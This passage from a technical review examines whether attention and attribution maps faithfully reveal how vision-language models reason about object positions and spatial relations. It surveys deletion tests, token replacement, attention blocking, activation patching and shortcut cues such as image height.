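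How well attention maps show which regions a model uses also depends on the model. Wahba and colleagues deleted the image regions that plain attention or WISH ranked highest, then scored how much this damaged the model's predictions. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to name the object in a photograph, the score was 0.18 for plain attention and 1.03 for WISH. For LLaVA-1.5 on the same task, the scores were almost equal, at 0.67 and 0.75. A good result for attention on an older model may therefore not carry over to a newer one.

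The results also depend on the questions. People can rarely guess the text in a photograph without seeing it, but they can infer many GQA answers from the surroundings. This would explain why every method in the table lowers scores more on TextVQA than on GQA. Lan and colleagues also found that removing a substantial fraction of the image tokens hardly lowered models' scores on a widely used test of whether they invent objects. On questions like these, even a perfect map might change few answers.

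How much of the image researchers delete also affects the result. If sinks and border patches rank highest, deleting an eighth of the image may miss the evidence, while masking 30%, as Mann and colleagues did, is more likely to cover it.

The grounder probably succeeds partly because its training rewards attention to relevant regions. Its design may also help, since it has to extract visual information through attention. The 47-point loss from masking shows that the grounder attends to regions the answer needs. But the language model also receives the image directly, so masking removes the evidence from both the grounder and the language model, and the loss doesn't show whether the answer depends on the grounder's output. To test that, a researcher would have to leave the image intact and replace the grounder's vectors.

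Faithfulness can vary even between inputs to the same model. According to *AnswerMap*, Song and colleagues found this in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (2026), where often no single attended region was necessary. We would expect this pattern when evidence is redundant, as with the two outputs for blue–red. Because faithfulness varies, an average over a dataset can hide a group of questions on which attention is a good guide, so a researcher should run the deletion test on a particular map before relying on it.

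AnswerMap's maps do well on these tests but have a weakness that matters for relational questions. If a query matches two objects, the map also lights up the two cells where their rows and columns cross. In the worked scene, blue is in cell 6 and red is in cell 23, so a query that matches both also lights up cell 21, which is empty, and cell 8, which contains the green circle. A strip that contains only red also can't show whether red is the furthest object from blue, because blue isn't in it.

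## Testing how vision-language models relate two objects

To answer "is the cup to the left of the bottle?", a vision-language model needs information about roughly where both objects are. Several recent studies test whether the answers depend on both positions. Many of them use What's Up, a dataset of photographs of pairs of objects in controlled positions, such as a cup on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table.

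### Attention to the two named objects

In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared attention maps from LLaVA-1.5 with the positions of the objects mentioned in the question. They used an automatic detector to draw boxes around the objects, then measured how closely each layer's attention matched the boxes. On one set of What's Up photographs, the match at layer 17 predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.948, while the match at layer 1 was close to chance, at 0.520. They also found that errors often coincided with attention to irrelevant objects.

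The location of the attention was informative here, although in the study described in the previous section, its sharpness had almost no relationship with correctness. Location was less informative on some other image sets, which Chen and colleagues attribute largely to detector errors.

The type of question could explain part of the relationship between attention and correctness. LLaVA-1.5 answered 60.3% of the questions in this set correctly, but it never got all four arrangements of the same pair of objects right. It was better at "left" and "right" than at "on" and "under". If attention also matches the boxes better when the objects are side by side, the match would predict correctness even if it had no effect on the answer. Computing the AUROC separately for each relation would test this.

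Chen and colleagues also changed the attention and measured the effect on accuracy. They multiplied the model's attention scores for the image by a constant before the softmax. If two patches have scores of 2 and 1, their weights relative to each other are 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling the scores sharpens the weights to 0.88 and 0.12, and halving them spreads the weights out to 0.62 and 0.38. They sharpened the attention when the model was confident in its answer and spread it out when it was not.

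This raised accuracy from 60.3% to 84.9%, but they had tuned the constants and the confidence threshold separately for each set of images. When they used one setting for four sets, accuracy on this set stayed at 60.3%. The method also changes every head in every layer, so the gain from separate tuning doesn't show that better attention to the two objects caused it.

### Replacing an object's tokens

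A more direct test is to remove one object's tokens. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this test with 614 photographs from What's Up. For each question, the model chooses from four possible answers about where a target object is relative to a reference object. In a separate task, the model must draw a box around each object.

The image encoder first processes the photograph as usual. Liu and colleagues then take every token whose patch overlaps the chosen object and replace its vector with the average vector from a large collection of other photographs. The language model receives the altered sequence and answers both kinds of question. As a control, they replace the same number of tokens at random positions.

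The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percent.

| Tokens replaced | Target located | Reference located | Relation correct | Relation correct, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 86.6 | 96.1 | – |
| Target | 19.6 | 86.3 | 94.8 | 95.4 |
| Target and a one-token border | 2.6 | 84.7 | 89.7 | 94.5 |
| Reference | 84.3 | 25.6 | 95.8 | 95.0 |
| Reference and a one-token border | 83.3 | 4.3 | 92.8 | 95.1 |

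Without the target's tokens, the model could rarely locate the target but could still identify its position relative to the reference object. Its accuracy on relative position differed from that under random replacement by 0.6 percentage points, or about four photographs. Also replacing a border around the target made a clearer difference of about 29 photographs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs a rough layout of the objects but not their exact boundaries.

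The two tasks require different levels of precision. The localisation score averages the success rates at three levels of overlap between the predicted and correct boxes (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). A box of the right size that is off by a quarter of its width has an overlap of 0.6, so it counts as a success only at the first level, although it would be accurate enough to tell left from right.

The model could also have worked out the relation from what was left:

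- The replacement vectors are all identical and fill the object's outline, so they may mark its position like a hole in the picture. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adding the border makes the hole bigger and accuracy still fell.
- If the photographer framed both objects, a reference object on the left of the picture suggests that the target is on the right.
- The image encoder had already processed the whole photograph, so other tokens may have carried information about the missing object.

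The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are inconclusive. Its relation accuracy hardly changed when Liu and colleagues replaced tokens, but it was only 24.8% to begin with, and guessing among four answers gives 25%. The format of the questions may explain much of this low score. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 to answer with a word such as "left", it scored 60.3% and 73.1% on the two sets of photographs from which these 614 come.

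### Layout information in the background

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) looked for that information in the other tokens. Their simplest images show three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model must name the colour of the square on a given side of the middle one.

Researchers trained a linear classifier on the squares' tokens to tell whether each belonged to the left, middle or right square. When they applied it to the background, tokens above and below a square mostly got the same label as the square, so the labels formed vertical strips across the image.

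To find out whether the model uses the strips, they swapped tokens between two images. Suppose the first shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, the second shows blue, green and red, and the question is which colour is to the left of green. They replaced the red and blue squares' tokens in the first image with the tokens for the same colours from the second. Every colour is still in its original place, but the red tokens now carry whatever the encoder recorded about being on the right.

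Exchanging only the squares' tokens did not reliably change the answer. When Cui and colleagues exchanged the whole strips, Qwen2-VL-7B answered "blue" instead of "red". The strips contain many more tokens than the squares (48 against four, if each strip runs the full height of the 12×12 grid). But the answer switched consistently to the colour on the opposite side, which disruption from the larger exchange would not explain on its own.

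Strips can arise in more than one way. The encoder of Gemma-3-4B adds a position vector to every patch at the start, which gives patches in the same column something in common, so the strips are present before the patches exchange any information. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the strips form over roughly the first five to ten layers of the encoder.

A strip might therefore record only a token's own column and nothing about the objects. To test whether the encoders also record an object's place in the order, Cui and colleagues shifted the row of squares so that the same spot held the rightmost square in one image and the leftmost in another. A classifier trained on both kinds of image could use the square's tokens to distinguish the two cases, so the encoders do record an object's place in the order.

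The language model can partly rebuild the order when it is missing, which Cui and colleagues describe as a backup mechanism. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the middle of an image, and took the background from an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing. In this condition, swapping only the squares' own tokens did change the answer, at layers 11 to 20 of the language model.

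In Pixtral-12B, the backup seems to be the main mechanism. Swapping strips had an effect only at layers 8 to 17, the same layers where its language model rebuilt the order in the previous test. Researchers therefore have to check where each model stores the layout.

The findings partly carry over to photographs. Cui and colleagues strengthened the order signal in all the image tokens of Qwen2-VL-2B, which corrected 54.5% of its errors on questions about left, right, above and below, compared with 13.1% for random directions. These figures use the best strength for each image. With a strength chosen on other images, strengthening the signal corrected 32% of new errors on left–right questions and 38% on above–below questions, about twice as many as strengthening random directions did.

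This matters for scoring maps against masks of the required objects. If a model reads the layout from the background, a faithful map would score badly. Replacing an object's tokens would also understate how much the model depends on that object, which may have happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment, although they used a different Qwen model. Painting the object out of the photograph before encoding avoids this, because the encoder then has no information about the object to spread.

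### Blocking attention to the objects

Replacing tokens changes what is stored at an object's positions, while attention blocking stops other tokens from attending to those positions without changing the tokens there. The researcher sets the attention scores for the chosen tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a weight of zero and redistributes their weight among the rest. If an object had 0.3 of a head's attention, every other token's weight is divided by 0.7.

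Liu and colleagues blocked attention from all the question and answer tokens, which come after the image, to the object tokens. They did this in groups of four consecutive layers and then in all layers at once, with random tokens as a control.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layers 16 to 23 were the layer group whose blocking reduced localisation most, while blocking several groups of early and middle layers affected relation accuracy. Blocking all layers reduced performance most on both tasks, and by much more than blocking random tokens did. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking all layers reduced localisation to nearly zero and relation accuracy towards chance, although relation accuracy was only 40.2% to start with.

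So the answers do depend on information read from the objects' positions, even though replacing the tokens there did little harm. This is likely because a replaced token can take in information from earlier image tokens in the language model's first layers, and the question tokens can then use that information. Blocking every layer prevents the question tokens from getting it this way.

The background strips remained readable throughout, so they were evidently not enough. This makes sense because a model that has located objects on the left and right must still identify which one is the cup. In the replacement experiment, one of the two objects was always intact, so the model could have identified the other by elimination.

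### Activation patching, layer by layer

Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, can also show what information a part of the model carries. Cui and colleagues used it to trace how Qwen2-VL-7B answers a question about three squares. In the first run, the squares were red, green and blue, and the answer was the left one, red. In the second, the squares had different colours, and the answer was the right one, black. They copied the last token's vector, from which the model predicts its answer, from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

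If the vector carries a position, the model should pick the right-hand square of the current image, so its answer should change to blue. If the vector already carries a colour, the answer should change to black.

| Layer of the copied vector | Answer | What the vector carries |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Red | Nothing yet that affects the choice |
| 20–22 | Blue | The position of the right square |
| 23–27 | Black | The colour itself |

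So the model first selects a position, then looks up the colour there. All five models showed the same three phases, at somewhat different layers. An attention map can't distinguish these steps because it would be bright at the chosen square in both.

### Which heads serve both tasks

Liu and colleagues applied patching to single attention heads. For up to 50 photographs per model, they used an image editor to paint out the target and fill in the background. They saved each head's activations from the original photograph, copied them into the run on the edited one, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Write *L* for the model's loss on the correct answer, which is higher when the answer is less probable:

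$$\text{share restored} = \frac{L_{\text{edited}} - L_{\text{patched}}}{L_{\text{edited}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

If the loss is 0.5 on the original photograph, 2.0 on the edited one and 1.4 after patching the head, patching removes 0.6 of the 1.5 increase, or 40%.

Most heads restored almost nothing. Liu and colleagues ranked the heads separately for locating objects and for judging relations. The two top-ten lists shared three heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B and two in each of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They conclude that the two tasks rely on largely different heads.

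The overlap between the top-ten lists is small but far larger than chance would produce. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 heads, so two random lists of ten would share 0.13 heads on average. The top-50 lists had only three heads in common in this model, about the same as the 3.2 expected by chance. A few of the strongest heads therefore seem to serve both tasks, while the lower rankings may be partly noise.

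Switching heads off also suggests that relations and localisation share more heads than the ranked lists indicate. Relation accuracy fell fastest when Liu and colleagues removed the heads ranked highest for relations, but it also dropped strongly when they removed those ranked highest for localisation. *Attention in Space* (2026) similarly found that only a few heads specialise in spatial functions, that removing them harms performance, and that amplifying them improves it.

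Patching can show only so much here because the target is missing from the edited image. A head that encodes only the presence of a cup might restore some of the answer without encoding where the cup is. Swapping the positions of the two objects would be a better comparison, because both images would then contain the same objects and differ only in the relation.

### Does attribution follow the direction in the question?

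Even a map that is bright at both objects doesn't show that the model compared their positions. In *CREG*, Tan, Feng and Du (2026) tried to measure whether attribution maps reflect the direction from the reference object to the target. Their method divides the image into eight compass sectors around the centre of the reference object. It adds up the map's values in each sector, giving less weight to distant patches, and takes the sector with the highest total as the map's direction. The error is the angle between this direction and the true direction of the target, so random maps have an error of about 90° on average.

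In the worked scene, red lies 56° below the horizontal as seen from blue, and orange lies 18° above it. If the sectors are centred on multiples of 45°, a map that is bright at red peaks in the sector 45° below the horizontal, which differs from red's direction by 11°. A map that is bright at orange peaks in the sector at 0°, which differs from red's direction by 56°.

Tan and colleagues tested six attribution methods on Qwen2-VL-7B with three sets of photographs. They compared the methods with a map that is uniform inside the target's box and zero outside it.

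| Map | VSR | COCO-Pairs | VG-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's box only | 32.7° | 15.0° | 14.2° |
| Best attribution method | 61.1° | 49.4° | 47.1° |
| Random | 89.9° | 94.2° | 91.4° |

The best methods were well above chance but 28° to 34° worse than the box. The box comes from the correct location of the target, so it isn't evidence of reasoning. Tan and colleagues present the gap as a finding about attribution methods, not about the model's internal representation.

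A map could also score worse than the box even if it is faithful. A faithful map should have some value at the reference object, where small differences between the object's left and right sides can change the compass direction. In a check with artificial maps, equal peaks at the two objects scored almost as well as the box, but those peaks were perfectly symmetrical. If the model uses background strips to determine the layout, a faithful map should also have some value there.

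They then tested whether the maps depend on the question. First, they kept the photograph and question the same and computed the map for each of the four possible answers. The maps barely changed, and the compass agreed with the chosen answer 24.9% of the time (chance is 25%). This result is weak evidence against the maps. If the cup is to the left of the bottle, the positions of the two objects are evidence for "left" and against "right", so a faithful map that ignores sign should be bright in the same places for both answers.

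Swapping the roles of the two objects in the question is a more informative test. The swap changed the direction of the compass by 98.5° on average, so the maps do depend on the wording. But two random directions differ by 90° on average, so the size of the change doesn't show that the maps reflected the new roles.

In another test, they moved the centre of the compass from the reference object to random points in the image. The error on COCO-Pairs fell slightly, from 58.1° to 54.0°. The error should have risen if the maps were organised around the reference object. Tan and colleagues point out that maps concentrated on the target would give the same result, since the target lies in the right direction from any starting point.

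Higher accuracy didn't come with better maps either. Extra training raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on VSR from 55.4% to 73.8%, while its compass error went from 61.1° to 61.7°. The training included a penalty for pointing in the wrong direction, but the penalty applied to a simpler signal than the maps used in the evaluation. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B, at 71.7%, was also more accurate than Qwen2-VL-7B before the extra training, and its compass error was 69.5°.

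### The right objects and an extra answer option

A model can also have the right relation available and still give the wrong answer. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in multiple-choice questions, reported in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*. When the options were "left" and "right", a model answered correctly in either order. When they added "behind" as a third option, it chose "behind" in all six orders.

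Ma and colleagues tested nine open models on computer-generated scenes with two objects, and counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly for every order of the options. They then looked for combinations of model, scene type and options where accuracy was perfect with two options and fell by at least 80 percentage points when a third was added. They found 55 such cases, from seven of the models. Because the researchers selected the most extreme failures, the cases don't show how common the problem is, but they are useful for finding its cause.

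Adding the third option hardly changed the attention maps. Across 1,072 scenes, the maps for correct two-option answers and wrong three-option answers had an average correlation of 0.978. In Chen and colleagues' photographs, errors coincided with misplaced attention, but the errors here evidently had a different cause.

The correlation alone doesn't show that attention was on the objects, because attention sinks would also make two maps similar. In the three LLaVA models, which account for 36 of the 55 cases, the region around the objects received 25% to 52% of the attention to the image. This region covered 10% and 14% of the image in two example scenes, so attention favoured the objects. But in Qwen2-VL-2B and InternVL2.5-1B, the region received only 3% to 4% of the attention. For these two models, the maps show that attention stayed the same, but not that it was on the right objects.

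Stronger evidence comes from the models' internal vectors. Ma and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the true relation from the last token's vector, and tested it on 7,443 wrong answers. Its accuracy averaged 99.8%, but only 13.7% when they retrained it with blank images. The models therefore still encoded the correct relation when they answered incorrectly, although a classifier's success doesn't show that a model uses the information.

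The drop in accuracy depended mostly on the meaning of the added word, not the number of options. Adding a spatial word as a third option lowered accuracy by 97.8 points, while adding a word such as "violin" or "quartz" lowered it by 16.7 points. In 97.7% of the errors with a spatial word, the model chose the added option. When Ma and colleagues kept two options but replaced the wrong one with the spatial word, accuracy fell from 100% to 16.3%.

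Activation patching showed that the answer changes about 60% of the way through the language model's layers. Copying the last token's vector from the two-option run into the three-option run restored the correct answer only from that depth onward. Copying in the other direction made correct answers wrong from about the same depth.

Finally, they trained only the language model, on scenes with a single pair of objects, and left the image encoder unchanged. On the 55 cases, accuracy with three options rose from 2.2% to 91.7%, so the encoder's output already contained enough information to answer these questions.

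## What a matching map leaves unproved

A wrong answer gives a researcher a reason to look for the mistake even if the map looks right, but when the answer is right and the map matches, there seems to be nothing left to check. An and colleagues read SARN's maps this way.

Take sound reasoning to mean a procedure that would also give the right answer in other scenes. To get from a matching map to sound reasoning, a researcher has to assume five things:

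1. The map is faithful, so the answer depends on the pairs it highlights.
2. The list of required pairs is right, and the network compares the objects at the stage the map shows.
3. The network uses the right property of each object, such as its position rather than its colour.
4. It makes the right comparison between them.
5. The maps the researcher looked at are typical of the rest.

A map can be unfaithful because rescaling a channel changes how the map ranks the object pairs without changing any of the network's answers. A high score on CLEVR-XAI doesn't show that a map is faithful unless we assume which objects the network used. A removal test can show whether a particular map is faithful, but the other four assumptions can still be false.

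### Relations worked out outside the pair stage

An and colleagues trained a baseline with no pair stage. It applies *g* to one cell at a time, adds up the outputs and passes the sum to *f*. It still answered 83.97% of the relational questions correctly, including almost all the counting questions.

*f* can compute relations from the sum if *g* outputs each colour's details in separate channels. In the worked scene, with rows and columns counted from 0, the sum could contain red's row and column (4 and 3) and blue's (1 and 1). *f* could then calculate that red is three rows and two columns from blue. To find the colour of the furthest object, it would have to do this for five objects and find the largest distance, which is hard for a small network. That would fit the baseline's weak results on this question.

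The convolutional layers can also relate some objects before the pair stage, because one cell's window may contain two neighbouring shapes. This may be why the baseline did better on questions about the colour of the closest object.

SARN and the relation network have convolutional layers and an *f* the same size as the baseline's, so they could work the same way. Their pair maps might then be bright at every object, which would match the long list well even though *g* compared nothing.

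A researcher can test whether *g* combines the two cells it receives. Let *b* be the vector of one fixed empty cell, including its coordinates, and calculate for each channel

$$\Delta_{ij} = g(o_i, o_j, q) - g(o_i, b, q) - g(b, o_j, q) + g(b, b, q)$$

Suppose *g* outputs 3 for red with the empty cell, 2 for the empty cell with blue, and 0 for the empty cell with itself. If it outputs 5 for red with blue, Δ is 0 and *g* has only added two separate terms. If it outputs 9, Δ is 4, and that 4 comes from the combination of red and blue.

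If Δ is zero for every pair in a relation network with *n* cells, the sum over pairs becomes

$$\sum_{i,j} g(o_i, o_j, q) = n \sum_i \big[g(o_i, b, q) + g(b, o_i, q) - g(b, b, q)\big]$$

Each term on the right contains only one cell of the image. The relation network would then compute nothing the baseline couldn't, whatever its pair map looked like. A non-zero Δ is weaker evidence, because ReLU layers make most inputs interact a little. For a question about distance, the researcher should also check that Δ changes as the two objects move apart.

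### The right object and the wrong property

A map shows where a network's evidence is, but not which property of an object the network used, because colour, shape and material all occupy the same pixels. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) demonstrates this with coloured handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in the training images, and the colours were mixed up in the test images. A convolutional network scored 100% in training and 23% on the test. When it mistook a zero for a nine because the zero was in the nines' training colour, the heat map still correctly highlighted the zero.

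CLEVR-Hans is a set of CLEVR scenes sorted into classes by the objects they contain. In the smaller version, which has three classes, every scene in the first class has a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training and validation images but can be any colour in the test images. In the second class, an object's material is similarly fixed in the training and validation images but varies in the test images. The third class has no such restriction.

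A convolutional network scored 99.55% on the validation images and 70.34% on the test images. Stammer and colleagues retrained it, penalizing differences between its Grad-CAM map and a mask of the relevant objects. The new maps clearly highlighted those objects, but test accuracy rose only to 70.77%. The penalty couldn't discourage the network from using the cube's grey colour, because the colour is in the same pixels as the cube.

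The same training helped more on the seven-class version, raising test accuracy from 84.50% to 89.26%. So getting a network to use the right objects can be worthwhile, even though it doesn't guarantee that the network will use the right properties.

Stammer and colleagues also tested a system that first converts the image into a list of objects and their attributes, then classifies the list. Its explanations include attributes as well as objects, so the researchers could penalise it for relying on the wrong attribute. The penalty raised test accuracy on three classes from 81.71% to 91.31%. The comparison with the convolutional network isn't entirely fair, because they had pre-trained the first part of this system to recognise attributes in ordinary CLEVR scenes.

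If a relational question asks for the colour of the object furthest from the blue one, and that object was red in most training images, a network could learn to answer "red" without measuring any distances. Its map might then be bright at the red object in nearly every image. Sort-of-CLEVR's random colours prevent this shortcut. In other datasets, the colour swap from the removal tests would expose it, if the researcher can edit the scene.

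### The right objects and the wrong comparison

A network can even use the right property of the right objects and still compare them wrongly. For "which object is furthest from blue?", it might add up the rows and columns between two objects instead of using the straight-line distance. By that measure, red is 5 away from blue in the worked scene, orange is 4 and yellow is 3. The blue–red pair would correctly have the highest value, and the network would also pass every edit listed earlier for this question.

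To expose the error, the researcher has to build a scene in which the two measures give different answers. If red moves to cell 21 and orange to cell 18, red is 3 cells from blue in a straight line and orange is 2.83, so the correct answer is still red. But red is three rows from blue, while orange is two rows and two columns away, so a network that adds rows and columns would get 3 for red and 4 for orange and answer "orange".

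Several studies from 2026 have found errors of this kind in vision-language models, mostly in questions about depth. In most photographs, objects further away appear higher, so a model can often tell which of two objects is further from the camera by comparing their heights in the image. Its map would be bright at both objects whether it compared their heights in the image or their depths.

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, rendered scenes in which height or apparent size is misleading about which object is closer. Qwen3-VL-8B identified the closer object 94.4% of the time when both cues were right, but only 42.8% of the time when height was misleading, which is worse than guessing.

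The model's image tokens contained the correct depth order in those scenes. Zou and Marttinen averaged each object's image tokens and trained a linear classifier to read the depth order from the difference between the two averages. They trained it on scenes where neither height nor size predicted depth, so it couldn't rely on those cues. On the scenes with misleading heights, the classifier was right 99.0% of the time.

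To test whether this information affects the answer, they strengthened it. If the classifier's direction indicated that object A was closer, they shifted A's tokens along that direction and B's tokens the opposite way. Accuracy when heights were misleading rose from 42.8% to 71.4%, so the depth information can influence the answer, but the height cue normally outweighs it. In Gemma-4-12B, the same method raised accuracy only from 34.0% to 37.6%.

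*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports an intervention on the cue itself, which mirrored the image encoder's code for a patch's height. In two models, depth answers that agreed with "higher means farther" then changed 25 to 36 percentage points more often than answers that went against it.

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) extends the test to commercial models and to other relations. In one rendered scene, the question is whether a pink cube would fit between a cylinder and a sphere. In the image, the cube is wider than the gap (132 pixels versus 60) only because it is closer to the camera. On the ground, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so it would fit. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it wouldn't.

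Over all such questions of medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was right only 33% of the time when the widths in the picture were misleading, and 57% of the time with more time to reason. The models could apply the definitions of the benchmark's five relations. When given those definitions and the objects' ground coordinates, they answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly. Their errors on the cube came mostly from comparing widths in the picture rather than on the ground.

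Dan adjusted for differences such as clutter, occlusion and how close each case was to the threshold, in case the misleading scenes were simply harder. GPT-5.5 was still 56 points more accurate on "fits" questions when the picture was not misleading. The test uses only the models' answers, so researchers can run it on models whose attention weights they can't inspect.

### How typical the examples are

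A random sample of SARN's maps, unlike selected examples, could show how often the maps fail to match. But even if 20 randomly chosen maps all match, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, because at that rate all 20 would still match about one time in twenty. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 300 randomly chosen maps that all match, which is easy to check if a computer scores them.

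A random sample has the same biases as the dataset. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) sorts the depth questions in two benchmarks by whether the rule "higher means farther" gives the right answer. In EmbSpatial-Bench, the rule is right for 80.9% of these questions and wrong for 10.7%. In the rest, the objects are at nearly the same height. A random sample of 20 of these questions would therefore contain about two that could expose a model relying on the rule.

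Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, answered 73.3% of the first group correctly and 41.7% of the second. On the other benchmark, CV-Bench-3D, the two scores were much closer, at 98.1% and 90.8%. The shortcut may not explain the whole difference, because photographs in which the higher object is closer could be unusual in other ways.

Min and colleagues therefore rendered scenes inside a tunnel, where an object can sit on the floor, walls or ceiling at any depth, so its height doesn't indicate its distance. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.78 when the height shortcut happened to be right and 0.36 when it was wrong.

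A researcher should report results separately for cases where the intended comparison and the likely shortcut give different answers, even if these cases are rare. Reading more maps from the common cases doesn't help tell the two apart, because both use the same objects there.

### Better accuracy after training on the right regions

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether a network's reasoning has improved when it becomes more accurate after training that rewards it for using the right regions. They studied two training methods, HINT and SCR, which make a network's answers more sensitive to regions that people consider relevant. Both had produced large gains on VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose common answers differ between the training and test questions.

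Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with the wrong regions. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Regions rewarded in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original network) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, changed throughout training | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The choice of regions made almost no difference. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the extra training worked by weakening the network's tendency to guess answers that had been common in training. To test this, they left out the regions and penalised the network for any answer, right or wrong, on 1% of the training questions, and it scored 48.9%.

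Training on the relevant regions slightly improved the network's use of them. Even after this training, the region that most affected the answer was among the three most relevant for only 29.76% of correct answers with HINT and 19.78% with SCR.

This result partly reflects the test, since a network can answer many VQA-CPv2 questions without the right evidence. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* states that if a test leaves no room for shortcuts, a correct answer implies that the network used the relevant objects and reasoned correctly from them. Such a test should therefore produce almost no correct answers that don't use the relevant objects. But on four tests meant to rule out shortcuts, answers of this kind made up 28% to 40% of all questions.

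The paper builds a stricter test by editing the description the network receives, changing the object that determines the answer, for example from a cat to a dog. The share of questions answered correctly without using the relevant objects fell to between 4% and 6%. On this test, the attention-based network UpDn relied on the relevant objects for 27.3% of questions but got more than half of those wrong, so using the right objects did not guarantee a correct answer.

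When the researchers retrained UpDn on inputs that always described the relevant objects correctly, its accuracy on the stricter test rose from 16.3% to 64.4%. It also relied on the relevant objects for 66.3% of questions. Use of the evidence and accuracy can therefore improve together, but the test has to require the evidence.

### Stages that don't do their named jobs

SARN's two stages make its maps easier to interpret, but a stage may not learn the job it was designed for. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested this on neural module networks, which build a small network for each question from parts with names such as "find", "filter" and "count".

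To check whether all the dogs in a photograph are black, for example, the network should find the dogs, filter out those that aren't black, and compare the two counts. Each "find" or "filter" step outputs a probability for every box an object detector has drawn. Subramanian and colleagues marked the correct boxes for 536 examples and scored how well each step's output matched them, from 0 to 1. The detector's imperfect boxes limited the best possible score to 0.89.

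One version answered 71.2% of the questions correctly but scored only 0.11 on its steps. In one case its "count" step gave the right number, three, although the probabilities from "find" were meaningless. This "count" step was a flexible network that also received the visual features of the boxes, so it could do the work of the earlier steps itself.

They then replaced it with a simpler "count" step that couldn't access those features. They also hid the rest of the sentence from each step, so that "find dogs" couldn't look for black dogs straight away, and pre-trained "find" and "filter" on questions with known boxes. The score for the steps rose to 0.47 and accuracy fell to 68.7%.

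SARN has the same weakness as the flexible version, because its later stages can compensate for a bad attention map. A smaller *f* would limit this, but would probably also lower accuracy.

Making the steps do their named jobs didn't always help with new kinds of questions. On photographs, the version whose steps matched their names worst tended to do best on longer or unfamiliar programs. But on questions about text, supervising the steps raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when the network was trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on questions about minimums and "less than".

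### What inspection is good for

Maps are still worth inspecting because they reveal gross errors. SARN produces its attention weights in the same run as its answer, so scoring all 9,600 test maps takes little more work than running the test. If the attention is regularly on a grey object when the question is about a blue one, the researcher has found a problem that accuracy alone might not show.

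Designs such as SARN also leave fewer pairs to check, and the researcher knows in advance where the attention should be.

Failing this kind of check also has practical consequences, especially when a network can't rely on common answers. Reich and colleagues compared networks on two sets of questions, one with the same mix of answers as the training data and one with a different mix. They used their removal test, not maps, to decide whether each answer was grounded in the relevant objects. With the same mix, UpDn was correct 57% of the time when its answers were grounded and 53% when they weren't. With the different mix, it was correct 44% and 30% of the time.

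A matching map with a wrong answer suggests that the error came after the network found the objects. Liu and colleagues and *SPD-Faith Bench* describe such cases. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes another, in which a model attended to the legs of three-legged animals but still miscounted them.

The table lists what a researcher can conclude from each combination of map and answer. The last column gives the share of questions in each row for OSCAR+, one of the networks Reich and colleagues tested, again based on the removal test instead of a map. Half the questions fall in the third row, though the removal test probably overstates that share.

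| Map | Answer | What it supports | Next test | OSCAR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Right | The network may have followed the stated procedure, but it could have used the wrong property or comparison | Edit the scene so that the intended comparison and the likeliest shortcut give different answers | 20.4% |
| Matches | Wrong | The network probably found the objects and went wrong afterwards | Check whether the correct relation is readable from its internal vectors, then strengthen it and see whether the answer changes | 6.0% |
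| Doesn't match | Right | The network used a shortcut, the map is unfaithful, or the list is wrong | Remove the required objects, then separately the highlighted ones, and compare the effects | 49.6% |
| Doesn't match | Wrong | The network may have used the wrong objects, but the map could also be unfaithful | Move the attention to the required object and see whether the answer becomes right | 24.1% |
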